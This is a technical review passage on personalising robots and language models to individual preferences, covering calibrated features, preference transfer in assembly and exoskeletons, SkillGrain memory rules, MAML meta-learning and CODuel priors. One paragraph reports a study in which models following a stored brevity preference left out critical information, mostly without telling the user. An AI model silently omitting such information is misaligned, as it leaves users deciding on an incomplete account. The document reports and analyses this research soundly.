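Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, learn a shared representation without asking people anything. Their method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), is meant for products such as powered exoskeletons, where regulators may require so much testing that a manufacturer can't offer every user a separate control program. PREC pools recordings of movement from all users and, ignoring their labels at first, trains an encoder network to predict how the robot's state will change in the next instant. It then freezes the encoder and uses its internal description of each movement as the representation.

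In the next stage, each user labels some short recordings as good or bad. PREC divides the users into a few clusters and fits one reward to each. It repeatedly assigns every user to the cluster whose reward best explains that user's labels, then refits the rewards. Each user also counts towards the other clusters with a weight of 0.05, so that a reward doesn't depend entirely on one or two people.

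Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users and four simulated walking or running robots. Each user labelled 50 or 100 recordings. When the labels contained no errors, the average user got a better result with three or five clusters than with one reward for everybody or a separate reward for each person. Replacing the encoder with an ordinary network lowered the average user's score from 0.766 to 0.643 for a one-legged hopping robot, but only from 0.798 to 0.784 for a running one. With 500 labels per user, separate rewards overtook the clusters on the hopping robot, much as separate metrics had overtaken the shared one for colours.

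This encoder may not suit a robot carrying coffee past a laptop. The scripted users cared about properties of movement, such as steadiness, speed and energy use, and a network that predicts movement is likely to represent these. A laptop on the desk has no effect on where the arm moves next, so the same training could produce a representation that leaves the laptop out. In SIRL's simulations, the network that learned to reconstruct paths without human input did badly in the arm world, which suggests a similar risk.

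The experiments also relied on the assumption that people perceive behaviour in the same way. Every scripted user judged a robot's movement by the same three properties, and the users differed only in how much weight they gave each one.

### Do people perceive alike?

Studies of ordinary objects give this assumption some support. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, people arranged pictures of objects by similarity, and the arrangements were positively correlated for 118 of the 120 pairs of participants. One person stood out by sorting the objects by shape instead of by category. However, two people's arrangements can be positively correlated and still differ a lot.

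In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) found much more variation. They asked 1,799 people questions about ten animals and ten American politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants saw each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. Agreement between different people averaged only 50%, which the researchers describe as people being as likely to disagree as to agree. This can't be a simple percentage of matching answers, because it fell as low as 33% for one concept, and when a large group chooses between two answers, at least about half of all pairs of people must match. Still, a statistical model that allowed for inconsistent answers found several distinct groups of people for a typical concept. From these groups, the researchers estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants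 in the population. They also found that people overestimated how many others would agree with them.

However, people who give different answers may still share the same concepts. Two people may know the same facts about penguins, but one may think first of where animals live and the other of how their bodies are built. In this report's terms, they may differ in the weights they use to judge similarity.

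*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested this explanation on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. One dataset used the same task as SIRL, in which people pick the odd one out of three faces. For people left out of training, a model of the average person predicted 58.8% of answers correctly. Personal weights on shared dimensions, estimated from 20 of each person's answers, raised this to 65.0%. Because people weren't choosing faces they wanted, these weights describe differences in how they see. Accuracy barely changed when the model could also reverse or mix the dimensions for each person, or when it allowed personal deviations for particular faces.

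In ratings of artworks, by contrast, 28% of raters disagreed with the population as a whole about whether abstract or figurative works are better. This is compatible with shared concepts, because a negative weight can express it. But Higashi tested for personal deviations only in judgements of faces, and people may well have their own concepts in other domains.

The weights can also change within one person. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that in 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is a distance, because people's judgements depend on context and on which object they compare with which. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can fit the judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context.

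There is therefore better evidence that people use the same dimensions than that they measure distance in the same way. SIRL needs only the shared dimensions, since each user's reward network can stretch or shrink the representation. Canal and colleagues' model also needs a shared measure of distance, which may be why separate metrics eventually did better on colours.

Neither method can help a user who relies on a dimension that the shared representation lacks. In the earlier laptop example, A and B would say paths P and R are the most similar of the three, whereas C, who minds only when a mug is over the keyboard, would pick P and Q. If most people answer like A and B, SIRL's training pushes P and R towards the same point. Bobu and colleagues froze the representation while learning each person's reward because that worked better, so C's comparisons can't separate P and R once they have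 merged.

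## Carrying a concept into a new situation or task

When people teach a concept only for their own use, they don't have to agree with anyone else on its definition, but their circumstances can still change. Someone who wants a robot to keep its hand well away from a hot stove probably won't care where the hand goes when the stove is off. A robot that has learned only to stay away from the stove will keep avoiding it even then.

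In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) let the situation change the concept but not the weights. They call a concept that adapts in this way a calibrated feature. If the robot instead learned a new reward for each situation, it would have to relearn everything the situations have in common.

### Distance from a stove that may be off

A calibrated feature takes the score of an ordinary concept φ, such as distance from the stove, and turns it into a new score:

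φ′ = φ′(φ(s), s)

Here s is the state of the scene. In the experiments it was a list of 23 numbers for the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person, and two further properties such as the stove's heat and the fullness of a cup. The network that computes φ′ has to learn which of these numbers matter. For the stove concept, it should learn that the safe distance depends on the stove's heat but not on the laptop's position.

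Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote a formula for how their simulated users thought about the stove. Distance φ runs from 0 (directly above the stove) to 1 (as far away as the scale goes), and heat c runs from 0 to 1. If the stove is off, φ′ is 1 everywhere. Otherwise

φ′ = (φ + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. A score of 1 means that the robot is fully respecting the concept.

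| Distance | Stove off | Quarter heat | Half heat | Full heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying every distance by a weight that rises with the heat could not produce this table. A weight of zero would account for a stove that is off, but any other weight would make moving from 0.5 to 0.7 gain twice as much as moving from 0.7 to 0.8. In the table, the two moves gain about the same at half heat (0.39 and 0.35), and at full heat only the move from 0.7 to 0.8 gains anything.

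The weight still determines how much the user will give up for the concept. Suppose the robot can pass the stove at a distance of 0.7 or take a longer route at a distance of 1, and the extra length reduces the reward by 0.5. For a user with a weight of 1, the greater distance adds 0.61 at half heat and 1 at full heat, so the longer route is worth taking either way. For a user in more of a hurry, with a weight of 0.6, it adds 0.37 and 0.60, so the longer route is worth taking only at full heat. Neither user wants the detour when the stove is off. The robot can serve both users with one calibrated concept and two weights.

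### Asking about one concept at a time

An ordinary preference comparison is a poor way to teach how a concept applies in a given situation, because a person may prefer one scene for an unrelated reason, such as the angle of the cup. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead use contextual queries. The robot shows two scenes and asks in which one it better respects a particular concept, given the situation. If the concept is distance from the laptop, an empty mug near the screen is better than a full one in the same place. If it is distance from the stove, the person can answer that any two scenes with the stove off are equally good.

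The network learns from these answers through the Bradley–Terry model, much as it would from feature traces. An answer of "equal" pushes the two scores together. These answers are the robot's main evidence about what doesn't matter, and training gives them ten times the weight of the others.

The researchers tested the method in three simulated kitchens, where an arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared it with networks that learned a shared representation from ordinary preference comparisons, based on one reward or on 10, 25 or 50 different ones. For this first stage, every method received 100 answers if the situation affected one concept and 300 if it affected all three. The researchers then tested how well each method learned ten new rewards from a few preference comparisons.

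With five comparisons per reward, calibrated features predicted 80% of choices correctly in the block kitchen when the stove's heat mattered, compared with 65% for the best competing method. Across the three kitchens, calibrated features led by 5 to 15 percentage points with five or ten comparisons when the situation affected one concept, and by 4 to 10 points when it affected all three. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the competing methods needed ten times as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy. That figure counts only the comparisons for the new reward, not the first 100 or 300 answers, so the saving grows as more tasks reuse the concept.

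Some of the advantage comes from the set-up. When only one concept depended on the situation, the researchers assumed the user would know which one, and used all 100 questions on it. The simulated users' rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated concepts, which is the form the method fits.

In simulation, the method also failed to learn its own leading example, that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. The researchers attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important situations. If heat can take any value between 0 and 1, a random scene will almost never have a heat of exactly 0, yet directly above the stove, the score falls from 1 to 0 as soon as the stove is slightly warm. The problem didn't appear in the user study, where heat had only eight possible levels, including "off".

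### What twelve people taught

Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then used contextual queries to teach their own versions of two concepts, distance from a stove and distance from a person. They answered 100 queries for each, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. They then viewed four unlabelled versions of the concept on a screen and rated how well each matched what they wanted, on a scale from 4 to 28. The ordinary concept averaged 12.3, while versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7. Stopping after 50 answers would therefore have made little difference to the average rating.

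Seven of the twelve people shared a general preference about the stove, and six shared one about sharp utensils. The others gave five variants of each. One person's stove rule did not apply when the robot was holding a spatula. Another person allowed spoons and spatulas anywhere but wanted forks and knives kept outside a fixed range.

A single reviewer grouped these preferences from one- or two-sentence descriptions and put all the vague ones together. Two people who both wrote "the sharper, the farther" may have had quite different distances in mind, so the groups could hide disagreement. They could also exaggerate it, since someone who mentioned a spatula may only have written a more thorough description. Either way, a robot that started with the most common version would have needed to correct it for about half of these users.

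Participants judged pictures of the concepts they had taught. They didn't use those concepts in a new task, so the evidence that calibrated features save effort later comes only from simulated users.

### From a short assembly to a model aeroplane

In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021), nineteen students each completed two assembly tasks in their preferred order. One had six steps and took about four minutes, and the other was a 17-step model aeroplane that took about nine. The software used each student's choices in the short task to predict what they would do next on the aeroplane.

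The two tasks had different parts, so the concepts had to apply to both. Two concepts recorded whether a step used the same part or the same tool as the previous step. The other four concerned physical and mental effort, which each participant rated. To represent a preference for leaving hard work until the end, the software multiplied a step's effort by the fraction of the task already done. A step with an effort of 4 scores 1 when a quarter of the task is complete and 3 when three quarters is. For people who prefer to do hard work early, another concept uses the fraction of the task remaining instead.

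With weights learned from the short task, the software predicted 86.6% of steps correctly, compared with 54.3% for random choices among the available steps. With random weights on the same six concepts, it still predicted 82.8% correctly. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from having suitable concepts and assuming that people plan ahead, and the individual's weights added only 3.8 points. Those weights helped most at the beginning, when people had the most freedom. The software predicted the first step correctly for 11 of the 19 people, while a random guess had a one in three chance of being right.

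Some preferences did not carry over. One person was putting off physical effort, but their last three steps in the short task also happened to need more concentration than the first three. The software inferred that they preferred to leave mental effort until late, and it got two of their 17 aeroplane steps wrong. Another person left a propeller part until the end, apparently for fear of breaking the propellers while working on the rest. Fragility had not come up in the short task, and none of the six concepts could express it.

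The first of these errors comes from a practice task that doesn't separate two explanations. Many sets of weights can lead to the same order of steps in a short task, so a demonstration doesn't show which set is right. This is harmless if those weights also lead to the same behaviour in the long task. To choose better practice tasks, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, simulate many sets of weights and score each task by how often two sets that lead to the same behaviour in it also do so in the long task.

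The study tested a high-scoring and a low-scoring practice task, each with six steps, on 19 people who then built the aeroplane. The high-scoring task led to 81% correct predictions and the low-scoring task to 75%. In the low-scoring task, all steps that shared a tool also shared a part, so people couldn't show whether they preferred to keep the same tool or the same part. The high-scoring task included steps with the same tool but different parts.

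Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, built a robot that fetched the parts it expected a person to need. It started with weights from the short practice task and adjusted them whenever it predicted wrongly. In a study with 18 people, 81.8% of its predictions were correct, compared with 79.2% when it started from random weights and adjusted those, and 76.9% when it kept the transferred weights unchanged. Learning during the aeroplane task therefore improved accuracy more than transferring weights from the practice task did. Meta-learning addresses a similar problem by using many earlier tasks to find a good starting point.

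The robot could also ask about a missing concept when a person took a step more than three places from where the robot had expected it. To test this, the researchers removed "keep the same part" from the robot's list and recruited ten more people. Adjusting the weights of the remaining concepts gave 71% correct predictions, and letting people add the missing one raised this to 84%. Because the researchers had changed the task so that more people would care about keeping the same part, the gain shows how much a missing concept can reduce accuracy when it matters, but not how often it matters. In simulation, adding concepts that the user didn't care about made predictions worse.

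### Exoskeleton settings at different speeds and loads

The wearer of a powered exoskeleton has to try each setting before judging it, which is slow and tiring. The best setting for a slow walk may also feel wrong at a faster pace. Baek, Park and Kim tested whether judgements made in one condition could reduce the number needed in another in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (September 2026).

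Their method fits one function for each person, without named concepts, to score every combination of setting and condition. It assumes that similar conditions have similar scores. In the researchers' simulations, the assumed correlation between scores was 0.61 for conditions half the tested range apart and 0.14 for conditions at opposite ends. A judgement at a medium walking speed therefore affects the estimated scores a good deal at a slightly higher speed but only a little at a much higher one.

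Nine healthy adults took part, three of them in both the ankle and elbow tests. Six people tried 101 ankle settings at each of three walking speeds. Six completed 26 elbow trials, covering 25 settings, in each of five combinations of load and prior exercise. For each person in each condition, the researchers fitted a reference model to all of that person's judgements. They then gave each method only a few of those judgements and measured how closely its scores correlated with the reference model's.

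With five trials per condition, sharing raised the correlation from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Separate models would have needed about eight trials for the ankle and six for the elbow to do as well. The researchers also considered a person who had given full feedback in every other condition and was starting a new one. The table gives the change in correlation due to sharing.

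| | 5 trials in every condition | 20 trials in every condition | 5 trials in a new condition, full feedback elsewhere | 20 trials in a new condition, full feedback elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | +0.076 | +0.015 | +0.135 | +0.029 |
| Elbow | +0.050 | −0.016 | +0.125 | −0.014 |

The benefit of sharing shrank as people gave more feedback on the condition in question, and for the elbow it became slightly negative. This may be partly because the reference was itself a separate model, trained on 26 elbow trials. A separate model trained on 20 of those trials was bound to end up close to it. When the researchers instead tested predictions of choices they had left out of training, sharing still helped the elbow group at 20 trials.

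In simulations, sharing raised the average correlation by 0.122 when preferences changed smoothly between conditions. When preferences in different conditions were unrelated, so that the assumption of similarity was wrong, sharing lowered the correlation by 0.123, which is negative transfer. An even mixture of the two gave no gain or loss. The stove formula is an example of a preference that does not change smoothly, since a barely warm stove is quite different from one that is off.

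In both human studies, preferences did tend to be similar under nearby conditions. But the researchers analysed judgements they had already collected, and did not use the method to choose a wearer's next exoskeleton setting.

### Which parts of a correction should last

Corrections to a chatbot's writing often combine lasting preferences with instructions for the current text. Someone who writes "Make this shorter, and mention the Louvre" may want shorter texts in future, but doesn't want the Louvre in all of them. *Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes SkillGrain, a method for separating the two. SkillGrain keeps a list of written rules for each user, which the language model reads before every new request.

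In one of their examples, a user asks for the abstract of a paper about SeaFish, a game in which people label images together. The user's feedback on the draft is that it is rather brief and needs more useful detail, and that it should work in the terms "semantic content creation" and "data interlinking" more naturally. SkillGrain splits this into separate requests and predicts whether each would apply to a different topic:

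| Request | Applies to other topics? |
|---|---|
| Make the text longer with additional useful details | Yes |
| Work in "semantic content creation" naturally | No |
| Work in "data interlinking" naturally | No |

SkillGrain saves the first request and discards the others. The user's next abstract is about paid online work, and the user asks only that "microtasks" fit in more naturally, so SkillGrain saves nothing. A third abstract, about public procurement, is the length this user normally writes and contains none of the earlier terms. Wang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

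*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, likewise keeps corrections that matter only to the current task out of long-term storage. SkillGrain's contribution is to train the model to decide which corrections to keep. The model's score rises with each user preference it handles correctly and falls with each one-off detail it saves. If it saves n details, that part of the score is 2⁻ⁿ. The benchmark checks three preferences: length, use of the first person and one habit of expression, such as exclamation marks. An update that handles all three correctly and saves no details scores (3 + 1)/4 = 1. If it also saved the two technical terms above, it would score (3 + 0.25)/4 = 0.81. The model receives separate feedback on the wording of each rule and on the decision to keep it.

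The researchers trained three small language models on emails, restaurant and business reviews, and forum posts. They tested the models on those three kinds of writing and on two unfamiliar ones, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The scores are out of 100 and are averaged across all five kinds.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saved rules | 70.4 | 73.1 | 77.0 |
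| SkillGrain's procedure by prompting alone | 69.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Training only in writing the answers | 80.0 | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| Strongest competing method | 80.4 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| SkillGrain | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.3 |

SkillGrain beat the strongest competing method by 1.1 to 1.6 points. Asking an untrained model to split and sort the feedback in the same way did worse than saving no rules in two of three cases, and barely better in the third. Training the model only to write its answers accounts for most of the improvement, and learning what to save adds about two points. Scores fell by 1.8 to 3.0 points when the model had to accept or reject each correction as a whole instead of splitting it.

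All of this feedback was simulated. Fixed rules compared each draft with the person's earlier writing, and a language model turned the differences into a natural-sounding paragraph. The benchmark also drew a sharp line, treating matters of style as lasting and names, facts and terms as temporary. Real corrections are often harder to classify. For example, "too casual" is a comment on style that may apply only to emails to one's manager, but it would probably pass SkillGrain's test of whether a request suits a different topic.

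Even with the clear line, only 80% to 82% of the rules SkillGrain kept on the two unfamiliar kinds of writing were correct choices. If the errors were independent, about two in three lists of five rules would contain at least one mistake.

These mistakes would persist because SkillGrain only adds rules to the list. This is also a problem when users change their minds. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents on users who reversed their earlier preferences. An agent whose memory could only grow succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for one with no memory. Even "make the text longer" could cause trouble, since it was a comment on one short draft and sets no maximum length.

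A rule that correctly describes a user's preference can also be wrong for a particular request. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested language models on 100 scenarios in which some of the information was critical to a decision. A stored preference for short answers led models to leave out critical information, mostly without telling the user. The effect was strong in Gemini and DeepSeek and weak in Luna and Haiku. SkillGrain either applies a rule to every later request or doesn't save it, so it can't record that a user wants short answers except when something important depends on the answer. A calibrated feature could express this exception as it does for the stove, but it would need a measure of how much is at stake, which is much harder to obtain than a stove's temperature.

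## Meta-learning from earlier tasks and users

A robot can benefit from earlier lessons without storing named concepts, by reusing learned numbers that may not correspond to anything a person could name. Nemlekar and colleagues' robot began the model aeroplane task with weights from one short practice task, but nothing had made those weights easy to correct. Meta-learning uses many earlier tasks or users to find a starting point from which a few examples lead to a good model. A related approach learns a prior, a probability distribution over what the next user is likely to want.

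### Two nested loops

The best-known algorithm is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in a reward model. MAML splits the comparisons from each earlier user i into a support set Sᵢ and a query set Qᵢ. The inner loop starts from θ and takes one or more training steps on the support set:

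θᵢ = θ − α∇L(θ; Sᵢ)

Here L is the Bradley–Terry loss on the user's comparisons. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the step size. θᵢ is the model adapted to user i.

The outer loop tests each adapted model on that user's query set. It then changes the shared starting point to reduce the total error after adaptation:

θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ L(θᵢ; Qᵢ)

This second gradient is with respect to θ, so the software has to compute how changing θ would have changed every adapted model. At the end of training, it discards the adapted models and keeps θ. Adapting to a new user then requires only the inner loop.

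Joint training on everyone's data minimises the error before adaptation, which can lead to a different starting point from MAML's. Suppose the model has a single weight, w, on closeness to a laptop. User A's best weight is −3 and user B's is −0.5, as before. A's comparisons determine the weight more precisely, so A's error is 2(w + 3)² and B's is ½(w + 0.5)². Joint training then gives w = −2.5, while MAML with α = 0.2 gives w = −1.

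| Starting weight | Total error before adapting | A's weight after one step | B's weight after one step | Total error after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 (joint training) | 2.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 | 1.30 |
| −1 (MAML) | 8.1 | −2.6 | −0.9 | 0.40 |

MAML's starting point is much worse for anyone who never adapts. But one step from any starting point moves A four fifths of the way to −3 and B only a fifth of the way to −0.5, so it is better to start near −0.5 when a step will follow.

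### Ten old robot tasks and six new ones

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied this algorithm to preference learning for robots. Earlier methods with neural-network rewards needed up to 50,000 comparisons to learn one robot-arm task, far more than a person would answer. In Hejna and Sadigh's work, each task has the role that a user has in MAML. They trained a reward model on ten simulated tasks and adapted it to six new ones, while the robot learned by trial and error to earn the reward.

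The new tasks took 200 comparisons each for closing a window or a door, 500 each for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for a sweeping task. This was a twentieth of what PEBBLE, the main earlier method, had used. The robot succeeded almost every time on nearly all six tasks. On every task except the button press, it eventually did as well as a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller number of comparisons.

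The twentyfold saving applies only to comparisons for the new task. The ten earlier tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. Software labeled these comparisons using reward formulas that engineers had already written. The method therefore suits a manufacturer with a library of simulated tasks much better than a household that has taught its robot ten things by hand.

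Whenever new answers arrived, the software returned to the shared starting point and adapted again to all the answers so far. A version that instead kept training its latest model did worse, though generally still better than PEBBLE.

One expert user then taught four simulated tasks with 36 to 100 comparisons each. The robot learned to close a window from 64 comparisons, which PEBBLE could not do. Hejna and Sadigh also tested a simpler reaching task with four users, all familiar with robot learning, who gave 48 answers per method. Their method beat PEBBLE for every user, but its performance declined once fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. Users could easily make mistakes because the software chose comparisons on which several copies of its reward model disagreed, and the two behaviors being compared often looked identical to a person. The researchers let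 people skip such questions and asked more questions chosen at random.

### A starting point for new users

Language-model developers face the same shortage of answers when they try to fit a reward model to one person. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each user as a task. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, scores a reply y to a prompt x as

rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ₁φ₁(x, y) + wᵤ₂φ₂(x, y)

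The two functions φ are small networks built on the internal representation of an existing reward model. Other methods also combine shared scoring functions using weights specific to each user. This one adds a shared starting value w₀ for those weights, chosen so that users' models predict well after adaptation. The inner loop takes one step from w₀ and changes only the weights, while the outer loop updates w₀ and both functions. Each training user's support set holds 10% of that user's data, so the method is trained to adapt to very little feedback.

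Hejna and Sadigh's inner loop can change every number in the network, including those that determine what counts as a good grasp or a closed door. In Meta Reward Modeling, adapting to a new user changes only the weights on two scoring functions, so replies that both functions score identically stay tied, like user C's paths P and R. Scaling both weights up or down together doesn't change which reply scores higher, so one user's ranking of replies in effect differs from another's by a single number. Cai and colleagues tried more functions and found no noticeable gain.

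They also wanted to avoid a starting point that suits only typical users. Their outer loop therefore minimises

Σᵢ σ((Lᵢ − τ)/γ) Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is user i's error after adaptation, τ is a threshold and γ controls how gradually the emphasis changes. They set τ so that half the users in each batch count as hard to model, and γ to 0.5. If τ is 0.7, an error of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.60 and an error of 0.5 gets 0.40. A stronger emphasis backfired: when the threshold singled out only the hardest tenth of users, accuracy fell overall and for the hardest users as well.

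Cai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, where people rated language models' replies in conversation, and on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on half the users and kept the other half unseen. Each unseen PRISM user had about six conversations, half used for adaptation and half for testing. Unseen users in the Reddit data supplied 50 comparisons for adaptation. The table shows the percentage of unseen users' choices that each model predicted correctly.

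| | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons per training user | Reddit, 150 comparisons per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling on a newer base model | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

The last row is the headline result, but most of the competing methods used the older base model, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. It shows a gain from personalisation of 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Most other personalised methods barely beat the single model or did worse, so it is unclear how much personal preference a method can learn from these data, particularly from PRISM.

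Much of what the method achieved came from its meta-learned starting point. When the researchers trained each user's weights separately on PRISM, without meta-learning, accuracy for unseen users fell to 63.1%, lower than with a single model for everyone. A few conversations were evidently not enough to personalise the weights from a poor starting point. Removing the emphasis on hard-to-model users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average and by 0.7 points for the worst-predicted tenth of users. Even with the emphasis, accuracy for that tenth was 37.9%, worse than guessing. This is partly due to chance, because the researchers used the same short tests to identify the worst tenth and to measure their accuracy. The study tested only how well the method predicted users' choices, not whether anyone received better replies.

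### Languages as tasks

Meta-learning can also adapt a model to a new language instead of a new user. Large collections of preference comparisons exist for only a few languages, and Lin, Son and colleagues try to make up for this with MAML in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026). One version of their method learns a starting point for the reward model, and the other learns one for the language model itself, using Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

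They meta-trained a small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, on four Romance languages and adapted it with 100 comparisons in a new language. An automatic judge then compared the adapted model's replies with those of the original model. The joint-training column reports a useful control, which trains on the same languages and removes only the inner loop.

| New language | Win rate, 100 comparisons alone | Win rate, joint training first | Win rate, meta-learning first |
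|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 53.7% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Slovak | 64.0% | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| Indonesian | 49.0% | 63.6% | 76.9% |
| Malayalam | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Kannada | 59.3% | 57.4% | 78.4% |

The advantage was smaller for BLOOM, a 7.1-billion-parameter model. After 100 comparisons in French, Catalan or Romanian, meta-learning led joint training by 1 to 5 points. With 40,000 comparisons, joint training led by 2 to 3 points in all three languages. Lin and colleagues expected the benefit to fade because meta-training had used fewer than 20,000 samples and the new language now had more than that.

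According to their theory, the inner loop improves on joint training if it moves the starting point from the joint solution towards the plain average of the tasks' best settings and the inner step is small enough. In the laptop example, A's and B's best weights average −1.75, but joint training stops at −2.5 because A's steeper error dominates. With an inner step of α = 0.1, MAML would start at −2.1, closer to the average. With α = 0.2, it would go past the average to −1, which is good for A and B after one step but no closer to the middle of the population than the joint solution.

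Meta-training on related languages helped no more than meta-training on distant ones. BLOOM adapted to French about equally well after meta-training on Romance languages, on a group of Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on a group of Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. This may be because the comparisons in the main dataset, Okapi, derive from the same set of instructions, Alpaca. The model may have learned what a good answer to an Alpaca instruction looks like, which would transfer to any language. If so, the result is little evidence of whether speakers of Kannada and French want the same things from a chatbot.

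### From a starting point to a prior

A starting point is one guess about the new user, whereas a prior can hold several guesses and drop those that prove wrong. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, compare this to a guessing game in which some of the yes-or-no answers are false. From training tasks, their software learns a space of short numerical task descriptions and a network that predicts which of two behaviours each description favours. For a new task, it draws a pool of candidate descriptions and asks a person to compare behaviours. It then picks the candidate that the fewest answers contradict, so a single mistaken answer need not rule out the right one. If every answer were correct and halved the pool, ten answers would suffice for 1,000 candidates. But the software always chooses from the pool, so a person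 who wants something unlike any training task gets only the closest match available.

In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) build a prior while the system is in use. Their method, CODuel, personalizes a mathematics tutor that can answer in six styles, such as a rigorous proof, a worked example or a series of leading questions. Students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For each question, CODuel shows answers in two styles and the student picks one.

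CODuel describes a student with seven weights. Six are for the styles, and the seventh is for how closely the student's choices follow an automatic rating of which style suits the question. After n completed sessions, the prior for the next student's weights is a mixture of bell-shaped distributions:

Π = λN(0, v₀I) + (1 − λ) Σₖ πₖN(μₖ, Σₖ)

Each component k represents a recurring pattern of preferences, with a centre μₖ, a spread Σₖ and a share πₖ. The first term is a broad distribution for students unlike any so far. Its share λ is at least 20/(20 + n) after n sessions, a minimum of 50% after 20 sessions and about 5% after 350. During a session, CODuel updates its estimates within each component and uses Bayes' rule to update the components' shares. If two components start with equal shares and the student's choices were twice as probable under one as under the other, their shares become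 two thirds and one third.

Puech and colleagues measure regret by adding up how far each of the two displayed answers falls short of the best of the six. If the best answer is worth 1 to the student and the displayed answers are worth 0.8 and 0.5, the regret is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Because the system must show two different answers, it can't avoid the gap between the best and the second best. Excess regret subtracts this gap, so if the second best is worth 0.8, the excess regret is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The researchers report how much of the excess regret of random pairs each method removes.

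The researchers tested 350 arrivals in each of three groups of students. A language model simulated the students from written descriptions that the researchers had not used to develop CODuel.

| Excess regret removed | Eight new profiles | Students combining several traits | The same, with personal quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Learning each student from scratch | 30% | 27% | 28% |
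| A prior centred on the average student (HierTS) | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| Best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The prior improved as more students arrived. CODuel's excess regret per student was 14–16% lower than when learning from scratch for the first quarter of students, and 27–31% lower for the last quarter.

A prior can cause negative transfer. HierTS, which treats each student as a variation on an average, did worse than learning from scratch on the eight profiles. Likings shared by all students explained only 7% of the variation in preferences in that group, compared with 13% in the other two, so the average was a poor guide to any individual student. Avoiding this did not require a mixture with several components. A single bell-shaped distribution with a learned spread did 7% worse than the mixture on the eight profiles but about 2% better on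 the other groups. A single narrow distribution did 9–30% worse. Knowing how widely students differ was therefore more useful than sorting them into types.

The same language model generated the students' choices and the regret scores, although CODuel also came first when a second model was the judge. To check the first model, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on the students' behalf. Its choices matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (70%). This suggests that the role-play fit the written profiles, but the study did not involve any real students.

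### When there is nothing to share

Puech and colleagues also tested CODuel on users whose preferences shared no structure. In a numerical simulation, they drew each user's weights independently from a distribution that favoured no direction, so earlier users revealed nothing about later ones. CODuel's excess regret was within 1% of the excess regret from learning each user from scratch, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Every other method that shared information between users had excess regret 48% to 207% higher than learning from scratch.

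CODuel avoided this loss with an evidence gate. Two learners predict each choice before the user makes it, one starting from the population prior and the other from scratch. The prior can influence which answers CODuel shows only after eight completed sessions, and only while the learner that uses it predicts better on average by more than half a standard error. In the simulation, CODuel without the gate had 13% more excess regret than learning from scratch.

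In a second control, the researchers used the tutoring data and shuffled the styles separately for each student, so that a liking for proofs in one student might become a liking for brief summaries in another. CODuel again stayed within 1% of learning from scratch, but so did the version without the gate. The evidence that the gate prevents harm therefore comes only from the simulation. The gate can also worsen performance slightly when sharing works. Removing it lowered excess regret by 1.5% in the group of students with combined traits.

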